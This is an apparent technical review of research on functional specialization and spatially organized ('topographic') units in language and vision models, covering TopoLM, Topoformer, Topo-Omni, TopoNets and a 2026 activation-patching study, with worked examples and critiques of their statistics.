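| Source of the neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
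|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Han and colleagues report overall averages of 25.9% within domains and 2.5% across them. Formal reasoning has the most weight in the within-domain average because it supplies 20 of the 46 tasks, and so 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. Weighting each domain equally lowers that average to 19%, still far above the 2.5% across domains.

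The neurons for all four domains are largely different, but they are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, so even the real order of the layers doesn't separate these groups well. The groups also aren't sharply bounded modules. The overlap between two tasks, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set, averaged 12.9% within a domain and about 6% across domains. For sets of equal size, a 12.9% overlap means that the two tasks share a little under a quarter of their neurons.

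Some of the overlap may come from the tasks' format. For example, seven of the nine physical reasoning tasks use the same prompt template. Han and colleagues found that similarity of meaning between prompts didn't fully account for the overlap. They also found that GPT-2, which can't solve the reasoning tasks, separates language from reasoning but doesn't separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other.

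Han and colleagues' language neurons seem much more specialized than those of AlKhamissi and colleagues, who concede that a model without its language units can't do any task presented in words. One reason may be that Han and colleagues swapped activations between two similar prompts, which preserves whatever the prompts have in common, including most of what the model needs to read them. This can't be the whole explanation, because they got similar results with zeroing. They also removed a smaller share of the model's neurons, from inside the MLPs rather than from the residual stream.

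### Groups based on connections, weights and joint activity

Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits, small sets of connections between attention heads and MLPs that are enough to perform a task. They tested five models on five formal language tasks, such as subject–verb agreement, and five tasks that need reasoning or knowledge. The median overlap between circuits was 0.15 for pairs of language tasks and 0.11 when a language task was paired with a reasoning or knowledge task. This gives little support to the idea of a single language network. However, circuits for language tasks did perform better on other language tasks than on reasoning or knowledge tasks.

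These circuits treat each MLP as a single component, so they can't reveal groups of neurons within it. But Kryvosheieva and colleagues also found only partial sharing among individual units. Different kinds of grammatical agreement used many of the same units, while several other areas of grammar shared few. No unit was in the top 1% for all 67 points of grammar.

Hanna and colleagues also discuss an earlier study that identified a "core linguistic region" among a model's weights. Setting those weights to zero harmed performance in many languages, but the study didn't check whether doing so harmed language more than other abilities.

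Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, grouped units by their joint activity. They used independent component analysis, which describes the recorded activity as a mixture of signals that are as independent as possible, and grouped the units that contribute most to each signal. Masking key groups, typically less than 2% of the units, seriously impaired the models, but the models could match their full performance with less than a tenth of their MLP units.

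The groups were less stable than those of Kryvosheieva and colleagues. Liu and colleagues made ten template groups from one set of texts and searched for them in 100 other texts from each of four sources. They counted a match if the overlap exceeded 0.2, which for groups of equal size means they shared more than a third of their units. They found many matches in GPT-2 but only 19 in ChatGLM3-6B, the largest of their three models. They suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, and that short texts provide too little data to separate so many groups.

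## Topoformer and TopoLM: language models trained with a spatial layout

The localizer studies found groups of related units without giving any unit a position. Topoformer and TopoLM give every unit a fixed position on a grid before training, and the positions influence what the units learn. Topoformer uses the grid to determine which units connect, while TopoLM keeps the connections of an ordinary transformer and adds a term to the training loss.

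### Pooling the queries

An ordinary attention head scores a pair of tokens by the dot product of one token's query and the other's key, so entry 5 of the query multiplies only entry 5 of the key. Binhuraib and colleagues arrange the entries of both vectors on a square grid, and each key entry multiplies the sum of the query entries in a circle around its position. They call this spatial querying. In matrix form, QKᵀ becomes QMKᵀ, where M has a 1 wherever a query entry lies in a key entry's circle and a 0 everywhere else.

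Their smallest example has three units and pools of two. The first key entry multiplies Q₁ + Q₂, the second Q₂ + Q₃, and the third Q₁ + Q₃. If the query is (2, 1, 0) and the key is (1, 3, −1), the ordinary score is 2 + 3 + 0 = 5. Pooling changes the query to (3, 1, 2) and the score to 3 + 3 − 2 = 4.

Pooling makes differences between neighbors less useful. If one query entry rises by 1 and the entry next to it falls by 1, the sum of every pool that contains both stays the same. Query entries therefore affect attention mainly through what they share with their neighbors, and training tends to make neighboring entries alike. The keys become organized too, because each key entry is matched with a pool of nearby query entries.

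### Local connections after attention

Spatial querying doesn't organize the values, which attention averages and then multiplies by an output matrix. Normally every output of this matrix depends on every value. In the full Topoformer, each output depends only on the values in a circle around its own position, which Binhuraib and colleagues call spatial reweighting. The layer then computes

softmax(QMKᵀ / √d) · V · W_local,

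where d is the length of a key.

Local connections alone did not produce much organization. Early experiments showed that the local weights had to start out large and positive, so Binhuraib and colleagues multiplied the usual random starting weights by ten and took their absolute values.

The signs of the weights affect how strongly neighboring outputs are correlated before training. Suppose the values are unrelated and two neighboring outputs share 80% of their inputs. If the weights have random signs, the average correlation between the outputs is zero, because a shared input often raises one output and lowers the other. If the weights are positive and spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the correlation is about 0.6. Some of the smoothness in these outputs is therefore present before training, and finding out how much training added would require measuring an untrained copy.

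Topoformer has only one attention head per layer. With several heads, the units could specialize by head, and the grid inside each head would not show this.

### What Topoformer gives up

Binhuraib and colleagues first trained single-layer models with 400 units to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The ordinary model had an accuracy of 0.83. The model with spatial querying had an accuracy of 0.81 and developed smooth maps only in its queries and keys. Adding spatial reweighting produced smooth maps in the values and outputs as well, but accuracy fell to 0.75. The model then misjudged 25% of the reviews, up from 19% with spatial querying alone, although Binhuraib and colleagues call its accuracy "slightly lower".

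Wider query pools lowered accuracy, while the width of the reweighting circles made no measurable difference. The model with both changes used narrower pools than the one with spatial querying alone, so pool width can't explain its lower score. The reweighting itself, with its unusual starting weights, is a more likely cause. Training was also less stable in the model with both changes.

They then trained Topoformer-BERT, which has 16 layers, on books and Wikipedia for 12 hours. It averaged 75.3 on GLUE, compared with 76.9 for a control with one head per layer and no spatial constraints. Nearly half of that difference comes from one test, in which the model rates how similar two sentences are (75.1 against 82.1). An ordinary version with several heads scored 78.1, so restricting the model to one head lowered the average by 1.2 points, and adding the spatial constraints lowered it by another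 1.6.

Nearby units were more alike than distant ones in all 16 layers, unlike in the control. This effect was strongest in the keys and queries and weakest in the values.

Binhuraib and colleagues also compared responses to eight sets of 76 sentences. In the keys of the last layer, three contrasts produced clear regions of preference, each with a different pattern: living things versus objects, concrete versus abstract sentences, and seeing versus moving. Contrasting grammatical with ungrammatical sentences produced much weaker maps, partly because the sentences in each pair differed by only one word.

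A region that prefers living things still responds to objects. The average activations for the two kinds of sentence were almost the same across the grid, and the map shows small deviations from this shared pattern. A classifier could also tell the categories apart about as well from the control's activations, so the control contains similar information, but its units do not form regions when plotted.

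Five people read 1,000 sentences in a scanner, and the two main patterns that their language areas shared with Topoformer-BERT also predicted responses to new sentences. Binhuraib and colleagues note that this match also doesn't depend on a topographic model, but with Topoformer one can draw the shared pattern on the model's grid next to the pattern on the brain.

### The smoothness principle

Topoformer follows earlier vision models that restrict connections to nearby units. TopoLM follows a second group of vision models, which leave the connections unrestricted and use a training loss that favors similar responses in nearby units.

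Lee and DiCarlo (2019), in *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography*, started from the idea that the brain saves wiring by keeping similar neurons close together. They gave the units in one layer of AlexNet fixed, random positions. During training, they penalized the network if the similarity between units didn't fall with distance as it does in recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of the visual system. In the trained networks, units that responded most strongly to faces clustered together.

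The face cluster formed even though the loss contained no information about faces. But training neighboring units to be similar will smooth the map of almost any preference, as in self-organizing maps. The more informative results are which preferences are strong, how many patches they form and where those patches lie relative to each other.

Five years later, Margalit, Lee and colleagues, in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*, applied the idea to nearly all the layers of a deeper network. They argue that the visual system learns generally useful representations while keeping responses smooth across its surface, and that this one principle can explain maps in both early and late visual areas. Their network developed a map of edge orientations in an early layer and patches for faces, bodies and places in a late one.

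They also changed the penalty, which had required the similarity of two units to equal a value set by their distance. In layers where all the distances were short, a network could achieve this only with abnormally high correlations between units. The new version requires only that closer pairs be more similar than distant ones, and TopoLM uses almost the same formula.

The maps showed no organization when the spatial term had zero weight, and they deteriorated when the weight was too high. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-organized MT Direction Maps Emerge from Spatiotemporal Contrastive Optimization*, found something similar in a network trained on video. Its map of preferred motion directions was fragmented at a weight of 0, smooth at 0.5, broken up again at 1.25 and uniform at 2.5.

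Margalit and colleagues chose their weight of 0.25 by comparing the maps with brain data, so the good match at that weight is partly a result of the choice. Several separate measures, in two brain areas, gave the best results at weights between 0.1 and 0.25, which is more impressive. The task also mattered, because a weight of 0.25 produced no category patches when they trained the network to name objects instead of having it learn without labels.

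Smoothness lowered accuracy here as well. A classifier trained on the network's output named objects with 43.9% accuracy, compared with 48.5% without the spatial term. The responses also became less varied, which brought them closer to human data. Margalit and colleagues also estimated how much fiber would be needed to connect the active regions of successive layers. Giving the spatial term more weight shortened the fibers but lowered accuracy.

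### TopoLM's loss, worked on four units

Rathi and colleagues brought this approach to language. For each of TopoLM's grids, they compute

SL = (1 − corr(r, d)) / 2.

For each pair of units, r lists the correlation between their activations, and d lists the inverse of the distance between them. The loss is 0 if similarity rises in perfect proportion to closeness, 0.5 if the two are unrelated, and 1 if they are perfectly opposed.

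Suppose four units sit in a row. Units A and B have a correlation of 0.8, as do C and D, and all other pairs have a correlation of 0. Pairs that are 1, 2 and 3 squares apart have inverse distances of 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

| Order in the row | Distance from A to B | Distance from C to D | corr(r, d) | Spatial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| A C D B | 3 | 1 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
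| A C B D | 2 | 2 | −0.55 | 0.78 |

The loss is lowest when neighboring units respond alike. Each unit's position is fixed, so a row that starts as A C B D stays in that order. Training has to change the weights until neighbors such as A and C respond alike.

Even the best order doesn't reach a loss of 0, because B and C are neighbors with nothing in common. A loss of 0 requires similarity to fall off gradually, for example with correlations of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 at distances of 1, 2 and 3. Correlations of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.02 would also give a loss of 0, because multiplying every entry of r by the same positive number leaves corr(r, d) unchanged. A low spatial loss therefore shows that similarity falls with distance in the right way, but not that neighbors are very similar.

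TopoLM's training minimizes the error in predicting the next token plus 2.5 times the spatial loss of each grid. Rathi and colleagues chose the weight of 2.5 after a search, because smaller weights produced too little organization and larger ones harmed the model's predictions.

A full grid has 306,936 pairs of units, so each training step computes the loss only in five randomly chosen neighborhoods per grid, each at most 11 by 11 squares. The loss never directly compares units more than 10 rows or columns apart, so any larger arrangement has to come from many overlapping neighborhoods.

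At the end of training, the spatial losses of all 24 grids added up to 0.108. If the loss were the same in every grid, the correlation between similarity and closeness would be about 0.99, so the spatial loss was close to its minimum.

### Verbs, nouns and concrete words

On the verb-noun test described earlier, TopoLM's maps had a Moran's I of 0.48, compared with 0.11 for the control. Smoothing raised TopoLM's score to 0.81, but smoothing alone gives noise a score of about 0.60. TopoLM's last MLP map shows separate areas for verbs and nouns.

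The corresponding human map scored 0.96. That score isn't directly comparable to TopoLM's, because the human map combines data from 22 people and each point on it has six neighbors instead of eight.

The verbs in this test came with "to" and the nouns with "the". When Rathi and colleagues repeated the test without these two words, the clusters became more distinct, which suggests that TopoLM was not just separating "to" from "the".

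The second test used single words. The verb-noun map had a Moran's I of 0.80 for concrete words such as "knit" and "goose", and 0.23 for abstract words such as "heal" and "clue". An earlier brain study had likewise found areas that distinguish concrete verbs from concrete nouns, but none that distinguish abstract verbs from abstract nouns. Rathi and colleagues didn't have the scans from that study, so they could compare only the general pattern.

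This is stronger evidence than the smoothness. The spatial loss has no term for verbs, nouns or concreteness, and both tests use the same grids. So the difference between 0.80 and 0.23, which does not appear in the control, must come from how the model responds to the words.

TopoLM also developed several clusters that respond more to sentences than to strings of made-up words. Most of the clusters had similar response profiles, as the language areas of the brain do. But they responded to lists of unconnected words at least as strongly as to sentences, whereas the brain's language areas respond more to sentences. The control differed from the brain in the same way, so the layout didn't cause the difference.

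### What TopoLM gives up

| | TopoLM | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on new text (lower is better) | 3.075 | 2.966 |
| BLiMP (grammar) | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| GLUE (language understanding) | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Brain-Score (prediction of brain responses) | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The first two rows suggest that the layout moderately reduces performance, though Rathi and colleagues conclude that it comes at "virtually no cost". The losses correspond to a typical probability for the correct next token of about 4.6% for TopoLM and 5.2% for the control. On BLiMP, where guessing scores 0.50, TopoLM's margin over guessing is about a fifth smaller than the control's.

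TopoLM's GLUE score, however, was higher. Rathi and colleagues trained the model further on each GLUE task before testing it, and they kept the spatial term during this training. They suggest that the term may have prevented overfitting. They trained only one model of each kind, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### What happens if we redraw the units

After training, TopoLM is an ordinary transformer, and deleting its table of positions or assigning its units to new squares would not change its outputs. Reassigning the units would break up the clusters on the grid, but the units that had formed them would still respond alike. Neighboring units on the original grid respond alike because the loss made them do so during training.

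In Topoformer, a unit's position determines which units it connects to. If we swap two distant units on the grid and reapply the distance rule, each connects to new neighbors and the model's output changes. We could preserve the output by keeping each unit's old connections, but some of them would then be longer than the rule allows.

Even so, a trained Topoformer can be rewritten as an ordinary transformer with one head per layer. QMKᵀ equals Q(KMᵀ)ᵀ, so we can multiply the key weights by Mᵀ once and leave out M. In the three-unit example, the key (1, 3, −1) becomes (0, 4, 2), and its dot product with the original query (2, 1, 0) is again 4. The local output matrix is already an ordinary matrix, with mostly zero entries.

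The local connections also don't limit what such a layer could compute in principle. The value matrix just before them connects every input to every value, with no nonlinearity in between, so it can do all the mixing that the output matrix can't. Pooling doesn't limit the layer either if M has an inverse, as it does in the example. Topoformer's grid therefore mainly affects which solution training finds, and the model's lower accuracy probably means that good solutions are harder to find with the grid.

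### Smooth maps without selectivity

When Rathi and colleagues ran the verb-noun test on Topoformer-BERT, its maps had a Moran's I of 0.66, higher than TopoLM's 0.48. But only 10.61% of its units had a statistically significant preference for verbs or nouns. On the second set of words, Moran's I was 0.60 for concrete words and 0.61 for abstract ones, and no unit had a significant preference.

A map can be smooth in this way even if its units have no real preference. Suppose two neighboring units have a correlation of 0.6 and neither distinguishes verbs from nouns. Each unit's average response to verbs will still differ a little from its average response to nouns, because the test uses a limited number of words. Since the two units respond alike to individual words, these chance differences also have a correlation of about 0.6. A map of many such units would have a Moran's I of roughly 0.6,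 even if we divided the words into two groups at random.

That fits Topoformer-BERT well, since its three scores are nearly the same whichever words are compared. The scores measure how similar its neighboring units are in general, so they aren't evidence of areas for verbs and nouns.

By the same reasoning, TopoLM's score of 0.23 for abstract words may be close to what general similarity between neighbors would produce alone, which would make its score of 0.80 for concrete words more convincing. One could check this by splitting the words into random halves many times and scoring the map from each split. Unlike shuffling the positions, this test keeps the similarity between neighbors and removes only the difference between verbs and nouns.

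Rathi and colleagues also tried a version of Moran's I that includes only connected "islands" of significant units. On the first verb-noun test, TopoLM scored 0.52 and Topoformer-BERT scored −0.51. The researchers interpret negative values to mean that dissimilar units lie next to each other.

A simpler explanation for the negative score may be that most of Topoformer-BERT's islands are tiny. If we calculate the mean within each island, an island of two units always scores −1, because one unit is above the mean and the other is equally far below it. A block of 2 by 2 units always scores −1/3. The researchers averaged over islands without regard to size, so many tiny islands could make the average negative.

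Topoformer-BERT lacked selective units in this test, but it did have clusters that preferred sentences to made-up words. Rathi and colleagues suggest that the results differ because its grid affects only attention, which relates tokens to each other, while the verb-noun items are just one or two words long. They also stress that Topoformer-BERT is not a proper control for TopoLM, because it learned from much less text, has a single attention head per layer, and reads in both directions.

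### A separate map for every layer

Rathi and colleagues gave TopoLM's units new random positions in every grid because, when they trained a version with the same positions throughout, the verb and noun areas had the same shape in every layer.

Each layer adds its output to the same 784 coordinates of the residual stream, so once an early layer has written a smooth pattern there, later layers can easily achieve a low spatial loss by repeating it. If the same regions appear in 24 maps, the model may have formed the pattern once and copied it, in which case the maps are not 24 separate confirmations.

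Shuffling the positions makes the model organize each grid from scratch, but it also means that the same square stands for unrelated coordinates in different grids. A verb area in the upper left of one grid therefore has no special relationship to whatever is in the upper left of the next. The residual stream adds together outputs organized in 24 different ways, so it need not be smooth in any of the layouts.

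TopoLM therefore has no continuous surface like the cortex. Rathi and colleagues point out that this limits simulations of electrical stimulation, because the current can't spread from one map to another. Margalit and colleagues also list separate sheets as a limitation of their vision model.

### Topo-Omni: vision, hearing and language on one sheet

In June 2026, AlKhamissi and colleagues presented Topo-Omni, which puts all its units on a single sheet. They started from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, an already trained model that processes images, sound and text. Its vision and audio encoders have 32 layers each, and a 36-layer language module combines their outputs.

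A trainable matrix inserted after each layer converts the layer's activations into a rectangular sheet with the same number of units. The sheets of successive layers are joined edge to edge, with the vision and audio modules side by side and the language module above them. The spatial loss has the same form as TopoLM's, but its neighborhoods can extend across the borders between layers and between modules.

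Topo-Omni was then trained on 4,364 videos, using captions written by the original Qwen model as the correct answers. This kept its behavior close to the original model's. On a test that combines images, sound and text, Topo-Omni scored 43.8%, compared with 43.4% for the original model and 43.7% for a version with the same extra training but no spatial loss.

The sheet's construction helps to explain why it does so little harm to the model. The inserted matrix that produces the sheet can mix and rearrange the activations until the sheet is smooth, because its inverse undoes these changes before the activations enter the next layer. In this respect, Topo-Omni's sheet resembles a layout fitted to a trained network, and a unit on the sheet may be a blend of several of Qwen's original coordinates. Training only the inserted matrices, with all of Qwen's weights frozen, would show how much of the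 organization they can produce on their own.

On the trained sheet, AlKhamissi and colleagues found clusters of units that responded to faces, scenes, objects, written words, speech and voices. Other clusters responded to language, difficult arithmetic and the beliefs of other people. The version without the spatial loss had about as many selective units, with preferences of similar strength, but they were scattered. The spatial loss made the least difference for language, arithmetic and beliefs. The researchers attribute this to the use of text in those tests, since the sheet was trained on video and sound.

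The main pictures show the sheet after smoothing with a width of 8 squares. Pure noise smoothed this much would have a Moran's I of about 0.97 by the formula given earlier, so the soft outlines in these pictures are weak evidence about the model. The comparison with the scattered version is better evidence, because both versions were processed the same way.

Some of the large-scale arrangement comes from the design. The order of the layers along the sheet reflects the model, but the researchers chose to put vision next to audio. The audio encoder has no preference for faces over objects because it never receives images. In the vision encoder, neighboring units prefer neighboring parts of the image, but the map lacks the clear pinwheels of the visual cortex. The audio encoder's map of pitch is locally smooth but doesn't have the brain's overall progression from low to high.

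AlKhamissi and colleagues also changed the activations of face-selective units. Pushing 15% of these units toward their typical response to faces made the model report a face for nearly every input. Suppressing the most selective 10% in the vision encoder almost eliminated the model's ability to identify faces, but it still recognized bodies, scenes and objects. These units matter for recognizing faces, but the researchers chose them by their responses, which they acknowledge is also possible in a model without a layout.

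Finally, they used Topo-Omni to look for brain areas that nobody had described. They grouped short film clips by content, kept the groups that produced distinctive responses in the model, and examined brain scans of 83 people who had watched the same films. Two groups, animals and natural landscapes, were associated with activity in the prefrontal cortex.

However, all the landscape clips came from one film about mountain biking, and all the animal clips came from one nature documentary, so the brain activity could reflect something else about those two films. The layout also played no part in choosing the groups, because the search scored each group by its median t-value over all units, which doesn't depend on where the units are on the sheet.

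## TopoNets and the test of whether map clusters are causal units

TopoLM and Topo-Omni make neighboring units alike by comparing their activations during training. TopoLoss, a method by Deb and colleagues, compares the units' weights instead. They used it to train image classifiers and small language models, which they call TopoNets. A later study used a penalty similar to TopoLoss to test whether the units in a cluster act together on the network's output, which a smooth map can't show by itself.

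### Blurring a layer's weights

TopoLoss gives every output unit of a layer a fixed place on a rectangular sheet, so the weights from any one input form an image with one pixel per unit. In the language models, Deb and colleagues applied this to the first matrix of each MLP, whose outputs are the hidden units. One of these models, GPT-Neo-125M, has 768 inputs and 3,072 hidden units in each MLP, so each of these matrices becomes 768 images of 48 by 64 pixels.

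At each training step, the method blurs every picture by shrinking it to a third of its height and width and enlarging it again. If Cᵢ is a picture, Cᵢ′ its blurred copy and N the number of pictures, the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ (Cᵢ · Cᵢ′) / (‖Cᵢ‖ ‖Cᵢ′‖).

Each term is a cosine similarity, which is 1 if blurring leaves the pattern unchanged. Training minimizes the ordinary loss plus τ times this loss, and a larger τ gives a smoother sheet.

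Suppose six units in a row have weights of 1, 1, 1, −1, −1 and −1 from one input, and the blur replaces each group of three with its average. The blur leaves these weights unchanged, so the similarity is 1. If the weights instead alternate as 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, the averages are 1/3 and −1/3, and the similarity falls to 0.33.

As with TopoLM, the positions are fixed during training, and one could delete them afterwards without changing the outputs.

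### Penalties on weights and penalties on responses

Two units with nearly the same incoming weights compute nearly the same sum for any input, so they respond alike. But units with quite different weights can also respond alike. If two inputs always have the same value, a unit connected only to the first can respond identically to a unit connected only to the second.

Truong and Hasson compared the two kinds of penalty in small convolutional networks, using the 11 by 11 grid described earlier. One penalty was the average distance between the weight vectors of adjacent units. The other was 1 − r, where r is the correlation between adjacent units' activations. For each dataset and penalty, they trained ten networks at each of six penalty strengths.

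The penalty on weights produced smooth activation maps, and Moran's I rose as the penalty was strengthened. The penalty on activations produced negative values of Moran's I, which means that bright and dim squares tended to alternate. Neighbors' activations were more correlated under the weight penalty than under the activation penalty, which rewarded that correlation directly.

Truong and Hasson explain that the networks easily lowered the activation penalty by making some pairs of units almost perfectly correlated and leaving the rest only weakly related. Another possible reason is that correlation ignores the size of a response. A unit with activations of 1, 2 and 3 on three images is perfectly correlated with a neighbor at 10, 20 and 30, but the map shows a dim square next to a bright one on every image. The weight penalty discourages this because the distance between weight vectors depends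 on size.

A loss that compares activations can still produce smooth maps, as TopoLM's does. That loss also requires similarity to fall off with distance, whereas Truong and Hasson's local activation penalty compares only adjacent units. When they tried a penalty covering all distances, the maps looked very different.

The weight penalty also made the networks more robust. When the researchers added noise to the final layer's weights, accuracy on handwritten digits fell by 5 to 10%, compared with 10 to 20% under the activation penalty. If neighboring units carry similar signals, errors in their separate outgoing weights can partly cancel. Without noise, moderate penalties lowered accuracy by up to 3%, and the weight penalty usually lowered it more than the activation penalty did.

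### What TopoNets give up

Deb and colleagues report that image classification accuracy fell by 7% when they applied TopoLoss to all the convolutional layers in the blocks of ResNet-18, a common convolutional network. Applying it in only eight places, as Margalit and colleagues had done with their spatial loss, reduced the drop to 3%. Deb and colleagues give the drop for Margalit and colleagues' network as 5% in one passage and 6% in another. That network learned without labels, so the comparison is loose. At the highest τ, the drop for ResNet-18 was 25%.

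The language models lost less performance. On the BLiMP grammar test, the GPT-Neo models trained with TopoLoss scored about as well as the ordinary one. The NanoGPT models, trained on up to 10 billion tokens of web text, came close to the ordinary NanoGPT models, and the gap didn't grow with more training text. Both designs have only about 125 million parameters, and Deb and colleagues list larger models as future work.

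They also swapped words in the text and measured how each GPT-Neo unit's response changed, to find how far back the unit's window reaches. Units with short windows formed clusters, as did units with long ones. TopoLoss has no term for window length, but units with similar weights will usually have similar windows, so some clustering was to be expected.

### Fewer dimensions and fewer weights

Deb and colleagues expected topography to make representations simpler. They measured this by effective dimensionality,

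D = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance of the activations along principal component i. Ten equally important components give D = 10, and a single dominant one gives a value close to 1.

Effective dimensionality correlated with map smoothness at −0.85 across the vision models and −0.96 across the language models. Its correlations with task performance were weaker and not statistically significant. The TopoNets paper concludes that topography, rather than poorer performance, lowers the dimensionality.

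Much of this follows from the definitions. For n units with equal variance, D equals n² divided by the sum of the squared correlations over all ordered pairs, including each unit paired with itself. If 100 units are uncorrelated, D is 100. If every two different units have a correlation of just 0.1, D is about 50. The smoothness score is also calculated from correlations between units. It is the difference between the highest and lowest values on a plot of correlation against distance. Making neighbors alike therefore tends to raise the smoothness score and lower D.

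Weak penalties can raise dimensionality instead. In the GPT-Neo models tested on general web text, dimensionality rose at τ = 1 and fell only from τ = 5 onward. Truong and Hasson also found higher dimensionality than in their control networks at the weakest setting.

Deb and colleagues then removed weights in two ways. In the first test, they zeroed up to 80% of the weights, starting with the smallest, and TopoNets lost less performance than ordinary models. They chose these weights without regard to where the units are on the sheet.

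The second test does use the layout. It shrinks the sheet so that each group of adjacent units shares one set of weights, then enlarges the layer's output to its original size. Removing 80% of the weights in the topographic layers this way reduced GPT-Neo from 125.6 million parameters to 102.3 million. The models with high τ kept most of their performance, while the ordinary model did much worse because its adjacent units are unrelated and can't replace one another.

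TopoLoss also shrinks and enlarges a picture of the weights at every training step. Its blur reduces the height and width by a factor of 3, more than the factor of about 2.2 needed to remove 80% of the weights. The networks were therefore trained to withstand almost exactly this change. The compression is still useful, and it shows that neighbors are largely interchangeable, but it doesn't show that a cluster has its own function.

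### Patching the units most active for a class

Gautam Ranka, Shubham Pandere and Aiden Ross D'souza addressed that question in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026). They trained nine vision transformers to sort photographs into 100 classes, using three penalty strengths and three random seeds for each. The penalty is simpler than TopoLoss:

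α Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

The sum runs over adjacent units i and j, and w is a unit's vector of incoming weights. The penalty applies to the attention output matrix in all 12 layers, so the units are the 384 numbers that attention adds to the residual stream. They are arranged on a 16 by 24 grid.

To measure the units' effect, Ranka and colleagues used activation patching in the sixth layer. For a class such as "goldfish", the procedure has four steps:

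1. Find the 16 units that are most active on goldfish images.
2. Run the network on a goldfish image and store those units' activations.
3. Run it on an image of something else, but replace the 16 activations with the stored ones.
4. Measure how much the network's score for "goldfish" changes, ignoring the sign.

They repeated this with 16 random units and divided the first change by the second. A ratio of 2 means the selected units changed the score twice as much as random ones. They did this for 20 classes in each network.

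They also measured how selective single units were. A unit's selectivity is (H_max − H)/H_max, where H is the entropy of its activation across the classes and H_max is the maximum possible entropy. Selectivity is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

| Penalty α | Patching ratio | Average distance among the 16 units | Selectivity | Accuracy |
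|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 10.60 | 0.234 | 61.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.27 | 10.53 | 0.235 | 61.4% |
| 1 | 2.79 | 9.95 | 0.236 | 59.6% |

The ratio rises with the penalty while selectivity stays the same. With 100 classes, a selectivity of 0.234 corresponds to a unit that responds equally to about 34 of them, so these units are far from specialized. Ranka and colleagues conclude that the penalty concentrates causal influence in "spatially local structures" without making single units more specialized. The table fits the claim about specialization well, but it doesn't fit the claim that causal influence becomes concentrated in local structures.

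### The selected units are not a cluster

Steps 1 to 4 never use a unit's position. Ranka and colleagues acknowledge this, and they measured the distances in the table afterwards to justify calling the sets clusters. Sixteen squares would be 10.62 apart on average if placed at random and 2.14 apart in a solid 4 by 4 block. At the strongest penalty, the selected units averaged 9.95, only 8% of the way from random placement to a solid block.

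Even slight grouping can produce that number. Suppose the 16 units form eight touching pairs, and the pairs lie at random places on the grid. Of the 120 distances between units, 8 are equal to 1 and the other 112 average about 10.62, so the mean is 9.98. Four separate blocks of 2 by 2 would lower the mean to about 8.7. The 16 units would hardly look like a region on the grid, even though the difference from the unpenalized networks is statistically significant (p = 0.0005).

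At the middle setting, α = 0.1, the average distance was almost the same as with no penalty (p = 0.66), but the patching ratio rose from 1.68 to 2.27. More than half of the total increase therefore came without any detectable concentration in space. Ranka and colleagues report the increase at 0.1 as highly significant, so the patching results do not have the threshold that they say the distances mirror.

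The ratio of 1.68 without any penalty also needs an explanation, and the selection rule provides one. Units that are most active on goldfish will usually be less active on other images, so swapping in their goldfish activations changes them a lot, while a random unit may hardly change. If two units have equal influence for the same change in activation, changing one by 4 has twenty times the effect of changing the other by 0.2.

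A penalty on weights could raise the ratio further without forming regions. If the 16 units push the score in unrelated directions, their effects partly cancel, and together they have about 4 (the square root of 16) times the effect of one unit. If their effects have an average correlation of 0.12, they have about 6.7 times the effect of one unit. That is two-thirds more, as large as the whole rise from 1.68 to 2.79. Such a small correlation is plausible because the penalty makes some units more alike, but nobody has measured it in these networks.

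That would still be a real change in how the network works. The selected units would act more as a group than before, and the study may have found this. But one could find the same group from a list of activations, as in the localizer studies.

"Sufficient" also overstates the effect. In a one-class version of the test, patching the selected units at the strongest penalty changed the class score by 1.03 on average. If the change is upward and the other scores stay the same, this would raise a probability of 1% to about 2.7%. Ranka and colleagues don't report how often patching changed the predicted class. They also give absolute changes only for the strongest penalty, so the ratio could have risen partly because random units lost influence.

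### Three networks or sixty results

The published p-value for the patching result is below 0.0001, based on 60 ratios for each penalty strength, from 20 classes in each of three networks. Classes in the same network share all its weights, so differences between them don't measure how much the result would vary between training runs. When Ranka and colleagues compared the averages of the three networks instead, they got p = 0.082.

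That test seems to use the single-class version, in which the ratios for the three networks at the strongest penalty were 3.77, 2.36 and 2.22. With 20 classes, they were 2.53, 2.89 and 2.97, much closer together and all well above 1.68. A test on these averages might be significant even with three networks. So the increase is probably real for this architecture, but the evidence is weaker than the main p-value suggests.

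This result didn't hold in a smaller transformer with four layers, where the ratio was 1.19 without a penalty, 1.42 at α = 0.1 and 1.12 at α = 1. Ranka and colleagues trained only one network per setting. They suggest that a shallow network may have too few layers to form such circuits, but the small network also differed in width, accuracy and training time, so their explanation remains a guess.

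There is some doubt about which penalty the researchers used. A network can always reduce a sum of squared differences by shrinking its weights, but in the main model the typical weight was 27% larger at α = 1 than with no penalty, and in the small model it more than tripled. This growth would be less surprising under the original TopoLoss, which ignores the overall size of the weights. The README for their code, IvLabs' *TopoSAE*, describes the project as based on the TopoNets paper but doesn't give a formula.

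### A sparse autoencoder that isn't sparse

Ranka and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the sixth layer's attention output to test whether the penalty reduces superposition. They describe a TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the k largest features for each token and sets the rest to zero. With their stated k of 32, no token could have more than 32 active features. But they report an average of 1,274 active features out of 2,048 without the penalty, and 1,134 with the strongest penalty.

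These numbers can't come from the autoencoder the paper describes. An appendix gives a likely explanation, which is that the main results may come from a design similar to a second autoencoder reported there. That one had 1,536 features, a penalty on total activation instead of a fixed limit, and between 1,189 and 1,316 active features. The IvLabs README repeats the reported 11% reduction but doesn't mention k.

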